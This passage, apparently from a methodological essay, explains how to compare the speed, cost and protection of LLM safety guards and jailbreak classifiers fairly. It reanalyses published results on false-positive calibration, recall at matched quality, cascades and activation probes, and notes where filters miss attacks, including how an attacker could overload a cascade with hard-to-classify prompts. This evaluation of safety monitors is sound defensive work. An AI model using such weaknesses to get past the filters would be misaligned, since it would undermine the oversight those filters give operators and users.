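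The rule comes from scientific computing, where researchers train machine-learning models to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers do. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found that researchers often compared the speed of a less accurate model with that of a solver on a fine grid. Under the same kind of comparison, a solver on a coarse grid can be orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend comparing models with an efficient solver at either equal accuracy or equal runtime.

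McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on speed or cost. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the two rules, and more than half broke the first. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard solver did better in seven. One claimed 1,000-fold speedup shrank to 7-fold, and a method supposedly 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. They chose mainly highly cited articles for the re-tests, so seven in ten should not be taken as the rate for the whole field. They judged all the articles themselves, but when they were unsure, they counted the article as following the rules.

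Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, applied similar rules to software that decides where to put material in a structure to make it stiff or conduct heat well. They had language models judge 28 speed claims from a random sample of openly accessible articles, and 8 failed the rule requiring matched quality. In seven of those, the article compared a learned model with a full run of the classical method even though the learned design was measurably worse. The count is uncertain because Yang and Wang's own review of the verdicts gave 11 failures, and the two models that coded the articles agreed only modestly better than chance on this rule.

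Yang and Wang's re-runs of published code are stronger evidence. For one design generator, the published times imply a 134-fold speedup. It was 79-fold when they ran both programs on one machine, and 19-fold with an efficient version of the classical code. When they stopped the classical code as soon as its design was as good as the generator's, the speedup was 3.5-fold. The rule they had originally planned for judging this compared only stiffness and gave 1.7-fold. They added a limit on material after the runs because some classical designs had matched the generator's stiffness by using more of it. These figures come from five test problems on one workstation. Another generator was still about 16,000 times faster than its developers' own classical code when quality was matched.

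Unlike a numerical solver, a guard model has a main setting, the threshold, that doesn't affect its speed. A guard scores each text and flags those above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more harmful texts and wrongly flags more harmless ones in the same time. To match two guards, the developer first sets both to the same false-positive rate and compares their recall. If the baseline has higher recall, changing its threshold won't make it faster, so the developer can look for a version that is smaller or writes shorter outputs and is only as good as the new system, and use that version's time. This can change the speed ratio a great deal, as it did for the smallest RealGuard model when Qwen3Guard-0.6B replaced GuardReasoner as the baseline.

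### Why equal F1 is not equal protection

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested two neural classifiers on jailbreak and harmless prompts whose spelling and characters they had altered. One was Gemma-2-2B, a small LLM they had turned into a classifier, and the other was the encoder DeBERTa-v3. Their F1 scores were nearly identical. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and class sizes.

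| System | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.687 | 56% | 7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.684 | 86% | 76% |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 100% | 100% |

DeBERTa catches far more attacks than the other classifier, but it also flags three quarters of harmless prompts, so no product could use it at this threshold. Flagging every prompt would give a higher F1 than either classifier.

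False positives lower F1 so little here because 53% of the test prompts are harmful. In most products, harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a product's million requests (0.1%) are harmful. A system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The table shows how much the false-positive rate matters if recall stays at 90%.

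| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

A difference of a few percentage points in the false-positive rate barely changes F1 on a balanced benchmark, but it can determine whether a product can use the system.

Averaging F1 over several benchmarks also hides differences in how well a system protects different groups of users. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English, which make up 80% of the harmful traffic, and 60% of those in other languages. Its overall recall is 88%, the same as that of a guard that catches 88% in every language, but it protects users of other languages much less well.

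Other summary measures have the same weakness. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites a precedent from privacy research, where some attacks meant to detect whether a person's record was in a model's training data looked strong on average accuracy but identified nobody at a realistic threshold. Privacy researchers now often report recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* finds that letting a model reason first can raise its accuracy in safety detection but lower its recall at the thresholds that matter. A reasoning guard is therefore not automatically the high-quality baseline in a speed comparison.

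### Setting both systems to the same false-positive rate

The developer splits harmless texts from the product's own traffic into a calibration set and a test set. Both systems score the calibration set. If the target is a 1% false-positive rate and there are 10,000 calibration texts, each system's threshold is its own 100th-highest score. The developer then keeps both thresholds fixed and runs both systems on the test set and on a separate collection of harmful texts. This measures each system's recall at nearly the same false-positive rate.

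This method needs only the order of each system's scores, which helps because the same score often means different things in different systems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates than some less accurate ones. Setting both systems to flag at "90% confidence" would therefore not treat them equally. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) converts every raw score into the false-positive rate that a threshold at that score would give. A converted score of 0.01 then means the same thing for both systems and for later versions of each.

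Guards that write their verdict as text usually also provide a score, which is the probability of the verdict token. Some systems, such as keyword lists and some hosted services, return only a yes or no. In that case, the developer can measure the yes-or-no system's false-positive rate and set the other system's threshold to match it.

The calibration set has to be large, because a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few highest scores. The table gives the range in which the actual false-positive rate will fall 95% of the time, if the calibration texts are a random sample of the traffic.

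| Harmless texts for calibration | Threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives an upper limit for this error. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*m*)), where *m* is the number of calibration texts. For 1,000 texts and a *δ* of 5%, that is 4.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 5.3% when the target is 1%. The limit is looser than the ranges in the table because it holds for every possible threshold at once.

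A larger calibration sample does not help if it comes from unrepresentative traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that judges AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. With its calibrated threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On harmless tasks with new wording and new source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from the first model and 69 of 192 from the second. The stricter threshold also reduced the problems caught in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to 1.

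The test should report the false-positive rate each system actually reached, not just the target. If one system reaches 0.8% and the other 1.6%, their recalls are not yet comparable. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports the rates reached by detectors that read a model's internal activations. It sets thresholds on curated prompts in one experiment and on real users' prompts in another, and checks each threshold on separate prompts of the same kind.

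### Four classifiers at a 1% false-positive rate

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares four existing safety classifiers. Three are LLM guards, and the fourth, Latent Guard, is a probe. The harmful prompts come from three public collections. The harmless prompts are 500 ordinary instructions and 250 prompts that look harmful but are not, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The comparison table includes the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

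| Classifier | Latency (ms) | AUROC | Recall, all prompts | Recall, ordinary harmless prompts | Recall, hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 50 | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 74 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 94–99% | 87–93% |
| Latent Guard | 16 | 0.959 | 57.6% | 49–76% | 31–61% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90 | 0.939 | 30.4% | 80–95% | 15–31% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, ShieldGemma catches 80 to 95% of the prompts in each of the three harmful collections when the harmless prompts are ordinary, but only 15 to 31% when they are hard. It scores many hard harmless prompts so high that keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold above the scores of most of the harmful prompts. Keeping the threshold set for ordinary prompts would preserve the higher recall but wrongly flag far more than 1% of the hard ones.

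The choice of harmless prompts changes the ranking. ShieldGemma beats Latent Guard on all three harmful collections when the harmless prompts are ordinary, but loses on all three when they are hard. A developer could make either one look like the better baseline by choosing the prompts. A fair comparison uses the mix the product receives, which for a medical or security product probably includes many hard prompts.

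Latent Guard is about three times as fast as WildGuard, but the small difference in their AUROCs (0.959 against 0.998) corresponds to a large difference in missed harmful requests. In the example with a million requests, both would raise about 10,000 false alarms, but Latent Guard would miss 424 of the 1,000 harmful requests and WildGuard only 4. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are both slower and less accurate than WildGuard, so on these figures neither is a useful baseline.

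These recalls are approximate. The paper sets the thresholds on the test data instead of a separate calibration set, which slightly inflates every system's recall. With only 250 hard prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the two or three with the highest scores. ShieldGemma's drop is far too large to be sampling noise, but differences of a few points in the last column could be.

### GuardChain: near-equal on familiar prompts only

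Majhi and colleagues asked whether lightweight classifiers on a CPU could replace neural ones on a GPU. These lightweight classifiers count words and short strings of characters, then pass the counts to a standard statistical model. The fastest is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with a single boundary. Another, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. They compared these classifiers with Gemma-2-2B and DeBERTa-v3, both fine-tuned on the same jailbreak data, and with Mamba-130M, a small neural network that reads text in sequence.

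They tested the classifiers in three conditions:

- Familiar sources: they mixed prompts from nine public collections and split them at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same collections.
- Unseen sources: the classifiers trained on four of the collections, and the test prompts came from the other five.
- Altered text: they automatically changed the spelling and characters of the familiar prompts.

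| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, unseen | F1, altered | Latency (ms) | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (words) | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3.4 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49.4 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24.3 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 27.5 | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 48.5 | $13.54 |

On familiar sources, the SVM is 14 times as fast as Gemma and about 80 times cheaper, with an F1 only one point lower. LightGBM costs about a fifth as much as Gemma but takes just as long. Majhi and colleagues estimated these costs by multiplying each latency by the hourly price of a rented machine, but they measured the latencies on other machines. By their formula, the SVM should cost $0.19, which would make it 72 times cheaper than Gemma.

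LightGBM and Gemma happen to have the same false-positive rate on familiar sources, about 2.5%, so their recalls are directly comparable. LightGBM catches 95.9% of the attacks and Gemma 97.1%. LightGBM therefore misses about 40% more attacks (131 against roughly 92), although the two F1 scores differ by only 0.6 points. Each also raises about 25,000 false alarms in the example with a million requests, which is too many for most products. Majhi and colleagues chose LightGBM's threshold to maximise F1 on data in which more than half the prompts were harmful, and a threshold chosen that way suits few real products.

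All the CPU classifiers fall below an F1 of 0.43 on unseen sources. F1 is nearly useless in this condition, however, because the test has 3,196 harmful prompts and only 100 harmless ones. Flagging everything would score 0.985, more than any classifier in the table. PromptGuard, an existing classifier that Majhi and colleagues also tested, did flag all 100 harmless prompts and scored 0.984. Recall and false-positive rates are more informative:

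| Classifier | Recall, unseen sources | False-positive rate, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 26% | about 3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48% | about 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67% | about 22% |
| Mamba-130M | 98% | 42% |

The classifiers that catch more attacks also flag more harmless prompts, so part of the difference may come from where each threshold is set. Setting all four to the same false-positive rate would settle this, but 100 harmless prompts are too few for that. LightGBM would still miss most attacks after a modest change of threshold, because it scored about 60% of them below 0.35, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Majhi and colleagues put the share of confident misses at 72%, but that figure counts every attack LightGBM missed, including about 400 that scored closer to 0.5.

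Mamba's result may not be a test on unseen sources, because Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of Mamba in all three conditions and do not state whether its training data included the five test collections. Training on those collections makes a large difference to the score. Elsewhere in the paper, a version of LightGBM that apparently trained on all nine collections has an F1 of 0.991 on the same test.

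The result on altered text has a similar problem. The paper reports that LightGBM beats Gemma by 26 points, 0.948 against 0.687, but in two other tables LightGBM's F1 on altered text is about 0.35. The higher-scoring version probably trained on altered prompts, since the paper lists a separate training set and threshold for that condition. If Gemma trained only on ordinary prompts, the 26-point lead shows the value of training on altered text, and LightGBM without that training does much worse than Gemma.

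GuardChain is a pipeline that applies fixed rules first, then LightGBM, and then Mamba for the prompts that LightGBM classifies with low confidence. On familiar sources it takes 33 ms and is 1.5 times as fast as LightGBM alone, but its F1 is 0.911, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM, so this is not a speedup at equal quality. Mamba alone is faster and more accurate than the pipeline. On unseen sources, the pipeline's F1 falls to 0.573 because LightGBM passes most of the attacks with high confidence, so they never reach Mamba.

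### How close is close enough?

Two systems will almost never have the same recall, so the developer has to decide before the test how much worse the new one may be. Medical researchers call this limit a non-inferiority margin and use it when a new drug is cheaper or safer than the standard one and only has to work about as well. In the example with a million requests, a margin of one percentage point of recall means accepting up to 10 more missed harmful requests. The new system passes on recall if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin, and false positives need a separate margin.

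A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two systems protect equally well, because a small enough test will produce that result for almost any two systems.

The size of the test limits how small the margin can be. If a system catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points. With 250 prompts at the same recall, the interval is ±3.7 points. If two systems each have 90% recall on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the interval for the difference between them is ±2.6 points.

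Testing both systems on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because only the prompts they disagree on affect the difference. If they disagree on 60 of the 1,000, the interval shrinks from ±2.6 to ±1.5 points. At that rate of disagreement, the test needs about 1,200 harmful prompts to give a new system that is truly as good as the baseline an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin, and about 4,700 with a one-point margin. A product with 0.1% harmful traffic would have to screen millions of requests to find that many. Most developers will therefore have to measure recall on a collected set of harmful prompts and false positives on ordinary traffic.

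Majhi and colleagues ran McNemar's paired test on the SVM and LightGBM. Of the 5,924 familiar prompts, LightGBM alone was right on 94 and the SVM alone on 54. The SVM is significantly worse (*p* = 0.0013), but only by 0.7 points of accuracy, with an interval of about ±0.4. It would still count as non-inferior with a two-point margin, but would just fail with a one-point margin. They report no paired test of LightGBM against Gemma, although their main claim is that the lightweight classifiers match the neural ones.

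Label errors also limit how precise a comparison can be. Suppose 0.5% of the texts labelled harmless are in fact harmful. A perfect system flags all of them, so its measured false-positive rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% allowance. A worse system that misses them gets a lower measured rate. These errors can hide a real difference between two good systems or even reverse their order.

The definition of "harmful" can be a larger problem than individual labeling mistakes. *Beyond AUROC* audited two well-known benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that their labels did not reliably track whether anyone could act on the harmful content. It therefore treats recall as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harm prevented. A developer can reduce labeling errors by asking reviewers to relabel the texts on which the two systems disagree, without telling them which system flagged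 each one. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the other texts, since both systems can misjudge the same text.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses machine learning, asks researchers to state which population a claim is about, why the test data represent it, where the labels came from, and how many cases are in each class. Reporting the class counts for GuardChain's test on unseen sources would show readers that only 100 of the 3,296 prompts are harmless.

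### Functions the faster system may lack

Llama Guard 3-1B had an F1 of zero in all three of Majhi and colleagues' conditions. The model works as designed, but it is designed to detect 14 categories of harmful content, which don't include attempts to talk a model out of its instructions. It therefore let almost all of those prompts through. Measuring a speedup over it in this test would compare two systems that do different jobs. Majhi and colleagues explain this clearly and rightly base their main comparison on models trained for the same task.

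A speed comparison is also unfair when the faster system does less than the baseline. The most common difference is in support for custom policies. An operator can change the policy of many LLM guards by editing a paragraph, as Uber does, but an SVM needs new training examples for each new rule. An encoder that takes label names as input accepts new labels but may not apply them well. If the product needs this flexibility, the test should include policies that neither system was trained on. The difference hardly matters if the policy rarely changes.

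Each language needs its own results, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Majhi and colleagues tested only English, so their cost ratios don't show how costs would compare for a product with users in twenty languages. A test on one kind of harm can also miss losses on another. Mamba's F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.63 to 0.30 when Majhi and colleagues went on to train it on jailbreaks. An operator who replaced a general guard with this retrained model would gain speed but lose much of the protection against toxic text.

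If moderators need explanations, the developer can add a second model that explains flagged texts and include its time and cost in the comparison. If the faster system lacks a function the product needs and nothing else supplies it, the two systems are not equivalent, regardless of their recall.

### When a weaker filter is still worth running

Developers of fast filters can fairly object that requiring matched quality is too strict, because the alternative to a fast filter is often no check at all. Suppose an LLM guard with 95% recall is so expensive that the operator can run it on only 5% of messages, chosen at random. It then catches about 4.75% of all harmful messages. A filter with 70% recall that is cheap enough to run on every message catches 70%.

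This is a good reason to run the filter, provided its false alarms are tolerable. The fastest model in Uber's tests would not meet that condition, because it rejected too many legitimate requests. A weak filter can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, where the saving depends on how many requests it passes to the next stage.

However, the objection supports reporting the speed and protection of both systems, not calling a weaker filter a faster equivalent of the LLM guard. For example, a report could state that Latent Guard takes 16 ms and catches 58% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while WildGuard takes 50 ms and catches 99.6%. An operator who can wait 50 ms should choose WildGuard, and one who can't may still find Latent Guard useful. It would also be true that Latent Guard is three times as fast, but neither operator could choose between the systems from that fact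 alone.

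## How much of the saving reaches the whole application?

Suppose a chatbot takes 4 seconds to write an answer, and a safety check delays each prompt by 400 ms before the main model starts. A new check does the same job in 25 ms, which is 16 times as fast, but the user's wait drops only from 4,400 to 4,025 ms, a 1.09-fold speedup. Even a check that took no time would give only a 1.1-fold speedup. If the old check already ran alongside a slower step, such as fetching documents for the answer, the new check would not shorten the user's wait.

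Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the check takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speedup for the user = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

In the example, *f* is 9.1% and *s* is 16. The formula applies when each step waits for the one before it. When some steps overlap, the only ones that count are those on the critical path, which is the chain of steps that determines when the user gets the answer.

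### Where the check runs

Let *C* be the time the check takes, *F* the time until the main model's first token, and *M* the time until its whole answer is ready. The user's wait depends on where the check runs:

- Before the main model, the first text arrives after *C* + *F* and the whole answer after *C* + *M*.
- Alongside the main model, with the text held back until the verdict, the first text arrives after *C* or *F*, whichever is longer, and the whole answer after *C* or *M*.
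- On a finished answer, the user sees nothing until *M* + *C*.
- On a streamed answer, with each piece held back until it passes, the first text arrives *C* after the model finishes the first piece, and the whole answer after *M* + *C*.

Suppose the main model produces its first token after 420 ms and another every 20 ms, so a 180-token answer takes 4,000 ms. The streamed check reads the answer in pieces of 20 tokens, and the first piece is ready after 800 ms.

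| Where the check runs | First text with the 400 ms check (ms) | First text with the 25 ms check (ms) | Speedup, first text | Speedup, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main model | 820 | 445 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| Alongside the main model | 420 | 420 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| On the finished answer | 4,400 | 4,025 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| On the streamed answer | 1,200 | 825 | 1.45 | 1.09 |

Moving a check can help more than replacing it. If the operator keeps the old 400 ms check but runs it on the streamed answer instead of the finished one, the first text arrives after 1,200 ms instead of 4,400 ms, a 3.7-fold speedup. Using the new check in the old position gives a 1.09-fold speedup. But the streamed check runs nine times per answer and judges incomplete text, so the developer has to test its accuracy again.

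A streamed check also has to keep up with the main model. In the example, the model writes a piece every 400 ms, and the old check is barely fast enough. A check that took 500 ms would fall another 100 ms behind with every piece, and the answer would finish after 5,300 ms.

Running the check alongside the main model wastes work on prompts that the check then blocks. It is also risky for agents, which may send an email or book a ride before the check finishes. Pal and colleagues rule it out for Uber's guard, so both of its checks delay the response, by up to roughly 200 ms per exchange given the limit of 100 ms per call. Some agents could start reading and planning while the check runs, as long as they take no action until it finishes.

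### When the check's own speed matters

The check takes up a larger share of the time when the main model's steps are short, as they often are in agents. Suppose the main model takes 1 second per step, with one check before and one after. Each step then takes 1.8 seconds in total with the 400 ms check and 1.05 seconds with the 25 ms check, a 1.7-fold speedup. This ratio is the same for any number of steps, but the time saved grows with each step and reaches 30 seconds after 40.

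In a voice assistant, the user hears silence until the first words arrive, so the speedup for the first text is the one to report. Slow outliers also matter more. *Reflex-Guard* recommends its logistic regression filter for voice assistants, but the filter's P99 latency is 326 ms, which a caller could hear as a pause.

At high volume, a faster check lets the operator use fewer GPUs even if users don't notice the difference. In that case, the developer should claim higher capacity rather than a faster product. For example, if 100 prompts arrive per second and each occupies a GPU for 400 ms, the operator needs at least 40 GPUs. At 25 ms each, three are enough. Batching would reduce both GPU counts.

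### Overhead as a percentage of the main model's time

Developers often report the time a check adds as a percentage of the main model's response time. A 25 ms check adds 25% to an answer that takes 100 ms and 0.6% to one that takes 4 seconds, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows which main model was used.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.5% to 6% for T3, which checks answers while the main model is still writing them. T3 learns what ordinary safe text looks like and flags text that differs from it. It uses three embedding models to turn text into lists of numbers, which it compares with stored safe examples. In the test, T3 ran inside the vLLM serving engine and checked each answer about every 20 words. It shared one H200 GPU with the main model, OPT-125M.

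| Prompts | Without T3 (s) | With T3 (s) | Overhead | Extra time per prompt (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.34 | 6.44 | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 38.01 | 40.29 | 6.0% | 0.5 |

The three embedding models together have about 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as OPT-125M, the model they check. Ganguly and colleagues chose OPT-125M because it generates text quickly, which tests whether T3 can keep up. The test is harsh in one respect, because a fixed delay is a larger share of a short run. If T3 added the same 2.3 seconds to a main model that took 100 times as long, the overhead would be only 0.06%.

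The extra time would probably not stay the same, however. T3 does most of its work when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and such a small model leaves an H200 idle much of the time. A large model that serves many users leaves fewer gaps, so the two would compete for the GPU. There is a hint of this in the table, where T3's extra time per prompt more than doubled in the larger run, when the GPU was busier (completing 132 prompts per second without T3 instead of 79). The overhead on a model of realistic size could therefore be lower or higher than 6%, and an operator has to measure it with their own main model and traffic.

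These figures also measure the total time for a set of prompts, not each user's wait. T3 appears to let text through between checks, so it adds little delay, but a user may read 20 words or more of a harmful answer before T3 stops it. The system can postpone a check when too few answers are ready to fill a batch, and the user may then see more of the harmful answer.

Ganguly and colleagues also timed several guards on finished answers. For a batch of eight, T3 took 69 ms and MD-Judge, an LLM guard, took 1,105 ms, so T3 was 16 times as fast. If those answers had taken 4 seconds to write, users would have waited 4.07 seconds with T3 and 5.11 seconds with MD-Judge, which is 1.25 times as long.

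Llama Guard took 677 ms for 8 answers, 1,376 ms for 16 and 2,676 ms for 32. That is about 85 ms per answer in each case, so the test code probably processed the answers one by one. A user with a single answer to check would wait about 85 ms for Llama Guard, much less than the published times.

### One system, two latencies

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, a safety pipeline for language models that summarise traffic messages and advise operators. It combines a rule filter, a small classifier, a language model restricted to a fixed output format, and a group of judges that vote on the result. The guardrail has a 95th-percentile latency of 118 ms, compared with 4.10 seconds for the large model behind it.

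Dewangan and Msahli rightly warn readers not to conflate these figures, but their list of contributions gives 118 ms as the "end-to-end latency". Advice takes more than 4 seconds to arrive, so a reader who stopped at that list would greatly underestimate the wait.

A faster guardrail can make little difference to the speed of the whole application. Dewangan and Msahli list a rival, CAPTURE, at 211 ms, which is over their 150 ms limit. Guarded-V2X is 1.8 times as fast as CAPTURE, but with a 4.1-second model behind both, the operator would get advice only 1.02 times as fast. The 150 ms limit is useful if the guardrail has to decide something on its own, such as whether to reject a message, but it is a poor guide to how quickly advice arrives.

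It is also unclear what the 118 ms covers. Dewangan and Msahli say it includes the restricted language model, which has 13 billion parameters. They ran their experiments on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the fastest GPUs of that size read about 1,000 GB per second. If the model's weights were 8-bit, the GPU would need at least 13 ms to read them for each token. The model could then write at most nine tokens in 118 ms, which is very few for a structured decision. Elsewhere the paper reports P95 response times of around 5 ms, which fits neither of the main figures.

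The best way to avoid this confusion is to time the whole application with no check, with the old check and with the new check, using the same main model and requests each time. The user's speedup is the time with the old check divided by the time with the new one. The delay each check adds is the application's time with that check minus its time with no check. Dewangan and Msahli define overhead the same way, but their published times aren't enough to calculate it. The guarded system takes 4.10 seconds and the unguarded models take 4.07 to 4.77 seconds, so the guardrail adds up to 30 ms or saves up to 670 ms, depending on which model is the baseline.

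### What a cascade saves

The average cost of a cascade depends on the share of requests that it escalates to the second stage:

expected cost per request = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

The cost can be time, money or GPU use. The second-stage cost should be the average for only the requests that reach that stage, because they may be longer or harder than the rest. Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit and the LLM in the second stage costs 50.

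| Escalated share | Expected cost | Saving over the LLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50-fold |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14-fold |
| 20% | 11 | 4.5-fold |
| 60% | 31 | 1.6-fold |
| 98% | 50 | none |

The first stage is 50 times cheaper than the LLM in every row, but the cascade saves that much only if it never uses the LLM. It saves nothing once the share of prompts it escalates reaches 1 minus the ratio of the first stage's cost to the LLM's, which is 98% here. That threshold is much lower when the two stages are closer in cost or speed. In Chen's live test of COGNIT-Guard, the two stages take 38.91 and 50.57 ms, counting the transfer to the encoder, so the cascade is faster than the encoder alone only if it escalates fewer than 23% of prompts.

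The escalated share depends on the traffic as much as on the cascade. Majhi and colleagues report that GuardChain escalated 1.9% of prompts from familiar sources and 20.3% of those from unseen sources. With costs of 1 and 50, the savings would be 26-fold and 4.5-fold.

A benchmark with too many harmful requests can make the saving look too small or too large. Suppose the first stage approves whatever looks harmless and escalates the rest, which includes 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark that is half harmful, it escalates 50% of requests and the saving is 1.9-fold. In a product where 0.1% of requests are harmful, it escalates 5.1% and the saving is 14-fold. But Yang's AgentTrust sends the LLM everything that its rules don't block, so a benchmark full of attacks makes its saving look too large.

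The developer should measure the share of prompts escalated to the second stage on the product's own traffic and report how much it varies. If that share rises from 20% to 60% during an attack or after a new feature launches, the second stage needs three times as many machines. An attacker could cause such a rise by sending prompts that the first stage can't classify confidently.

### The slowest requests in a cascade

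An escalated request takes longer than it would with the LLM alone because it also goes through the first stage. Suppose the first stage always takes 10 ms and the LLM always takes 500 ms. If 4% of requests escalate, the cascade's P95 is 10 ms. If 6% escalate, the average is 40 ms, which is 12.5 times faster than the LLM alone, but the P95 is 510 ms, which is slower. A developer who reported only the average would miss that slowdown.

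LLM latencies vary in practice, so escalating more than 5% of requests does not always make the cascade's P95 worse than the LLM's P95 on all traffic. If 20% of requests escalate, the slowest 5% of all requests are roughly the slowest quarter of the escalated ones. The cascade's P95 is then roughly the first stage's time plus the LLM's 75th percentile on escalated requests. This can be lower than the LLM's P95 if the LLM's times vary a lot. It is likely to be higher if the LLM's times are steady, or if escalated texts tend to be long.

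In Chen's live test, where 7 of 130 prompts escalated, the cascade's median was 39.47 ms and its P95 was 76.25 ms. The encoder alone had a P95 of 23.44 ms, or about 52 ms with the transfer between processors added. The slowest 5% of 130 prompts is six or seven prompts, so the cascade's P95 lies at the edge of the escalated group. It would probably have been much lower with one or two fewer escalations, so the P95 from such a small test is unreliable.

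An operator can avoid the extra delay by starting both stages at once and cancelling the LLM call when the first stage is confident. Escalated requests then take no longer than with the LLM alone. But the LLM starts work on every request, so the operator loses part of the saving.

### Checks that reuse the main model's work

A probe's speedup depends on whether it shares the main model's forward pass. The probe in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* takes 4 ms when it shares that pass, which makes it 13 to 23 times as fast as separate guards that take 50 to 90 ms. When it runs alone, it takes 26 ms and is only 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

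The main version of the probe takes activations from one layer, keeps the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, and combines them into a single score using fixed weights. For the smallest models tested, this takes fewer than 1,000 multiplications, so most of the 4 ms is probably software overhead.

The guards had faster hardware in this comparison, a desktop RTX 3090, while the probe ran on a laptop GPU. But the probe had the advantage of smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters in its main tests compared with 7 to 9 billion for the guards. A probe that ran alone on an 8-billion-parameter model would need a pass about as long as a guard's, so the 26 ms does not apply to larger models.

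The 4 ms figure is fair if the main model would process the same prompt anyway and the operator can read its activations. This usually requires the operator to run an open model on its own machines or control the software that serves the model. A company that sends prompts to another company's hosted model normally cannot add a probe. Chen raises this objection and adds that a probe cannot stop a prompt before the main model starts reading it. Chen's comparison table lists probes at roughly 45 to 90 ms because those figures include the main model's prefill.

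Both ways of counting can be correct. The verdict arrives only after the main model has run at least as far as the probe's layer, so the time to verdict includes most or all of prefill. But the user waits for prefill with or without a probe, so the probe adds only about 4 ms to that wait. When a prompt is blocked, though, the operator pays for a prefill that an earlier check would have avoided. This hardly matters if 0.1% of prompts are harmful, but it could matter during a large attack.

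The probe must also work on the text in the form the main model receives. The main accuracy tests used plain prompts, but a chat model receives them wrapped in a template that marks who is speaking. A probe that reads plain prompts would need its own pass through the chat model, so the 4 ms figure would not apply. On four chat models, a version that reads the last token of the templated prompt caught 91% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 81% for the main version on plain prompts. None of these tests included earlier turns of a conversation.

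Even 91% is below the recall of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the same collection of prompts, so the comparison is not at matched quality. The developer also has to refit the probe when the main model changes. When the researcher fitted a probe to the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the chat version, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a probe fitted to the chat version caught 75%. In the three other model families, recall fell by at most 7 points. Refitting takes only 100 examples of each class, but the developer has to repeat the accuracy test each time.

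Whether a probe saves the user time depends on how the separate guard would have run. In the earlier example, the main model's first token arrives after 420 ms, or about 424 ms with a probe. A separate 50 ms guard delays the first token to 470 ms if it runs before the main model, but adds no delay if it runs alongside the main model on its own GPU. In the second case, using the probe instead saves a GPU but makes the user wait about 4 ms longer.

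## How should costs be compared?

"Cheaper" can refer to four different quantities:

- the price paid, which is what a supplier charges the operator per request or per hour;
- machine time, which is how long a request occupies a particular machine;
- computation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a model performs;
- total cost of ownership, which adds training, maintenance, staff and the consequences of mistakes.

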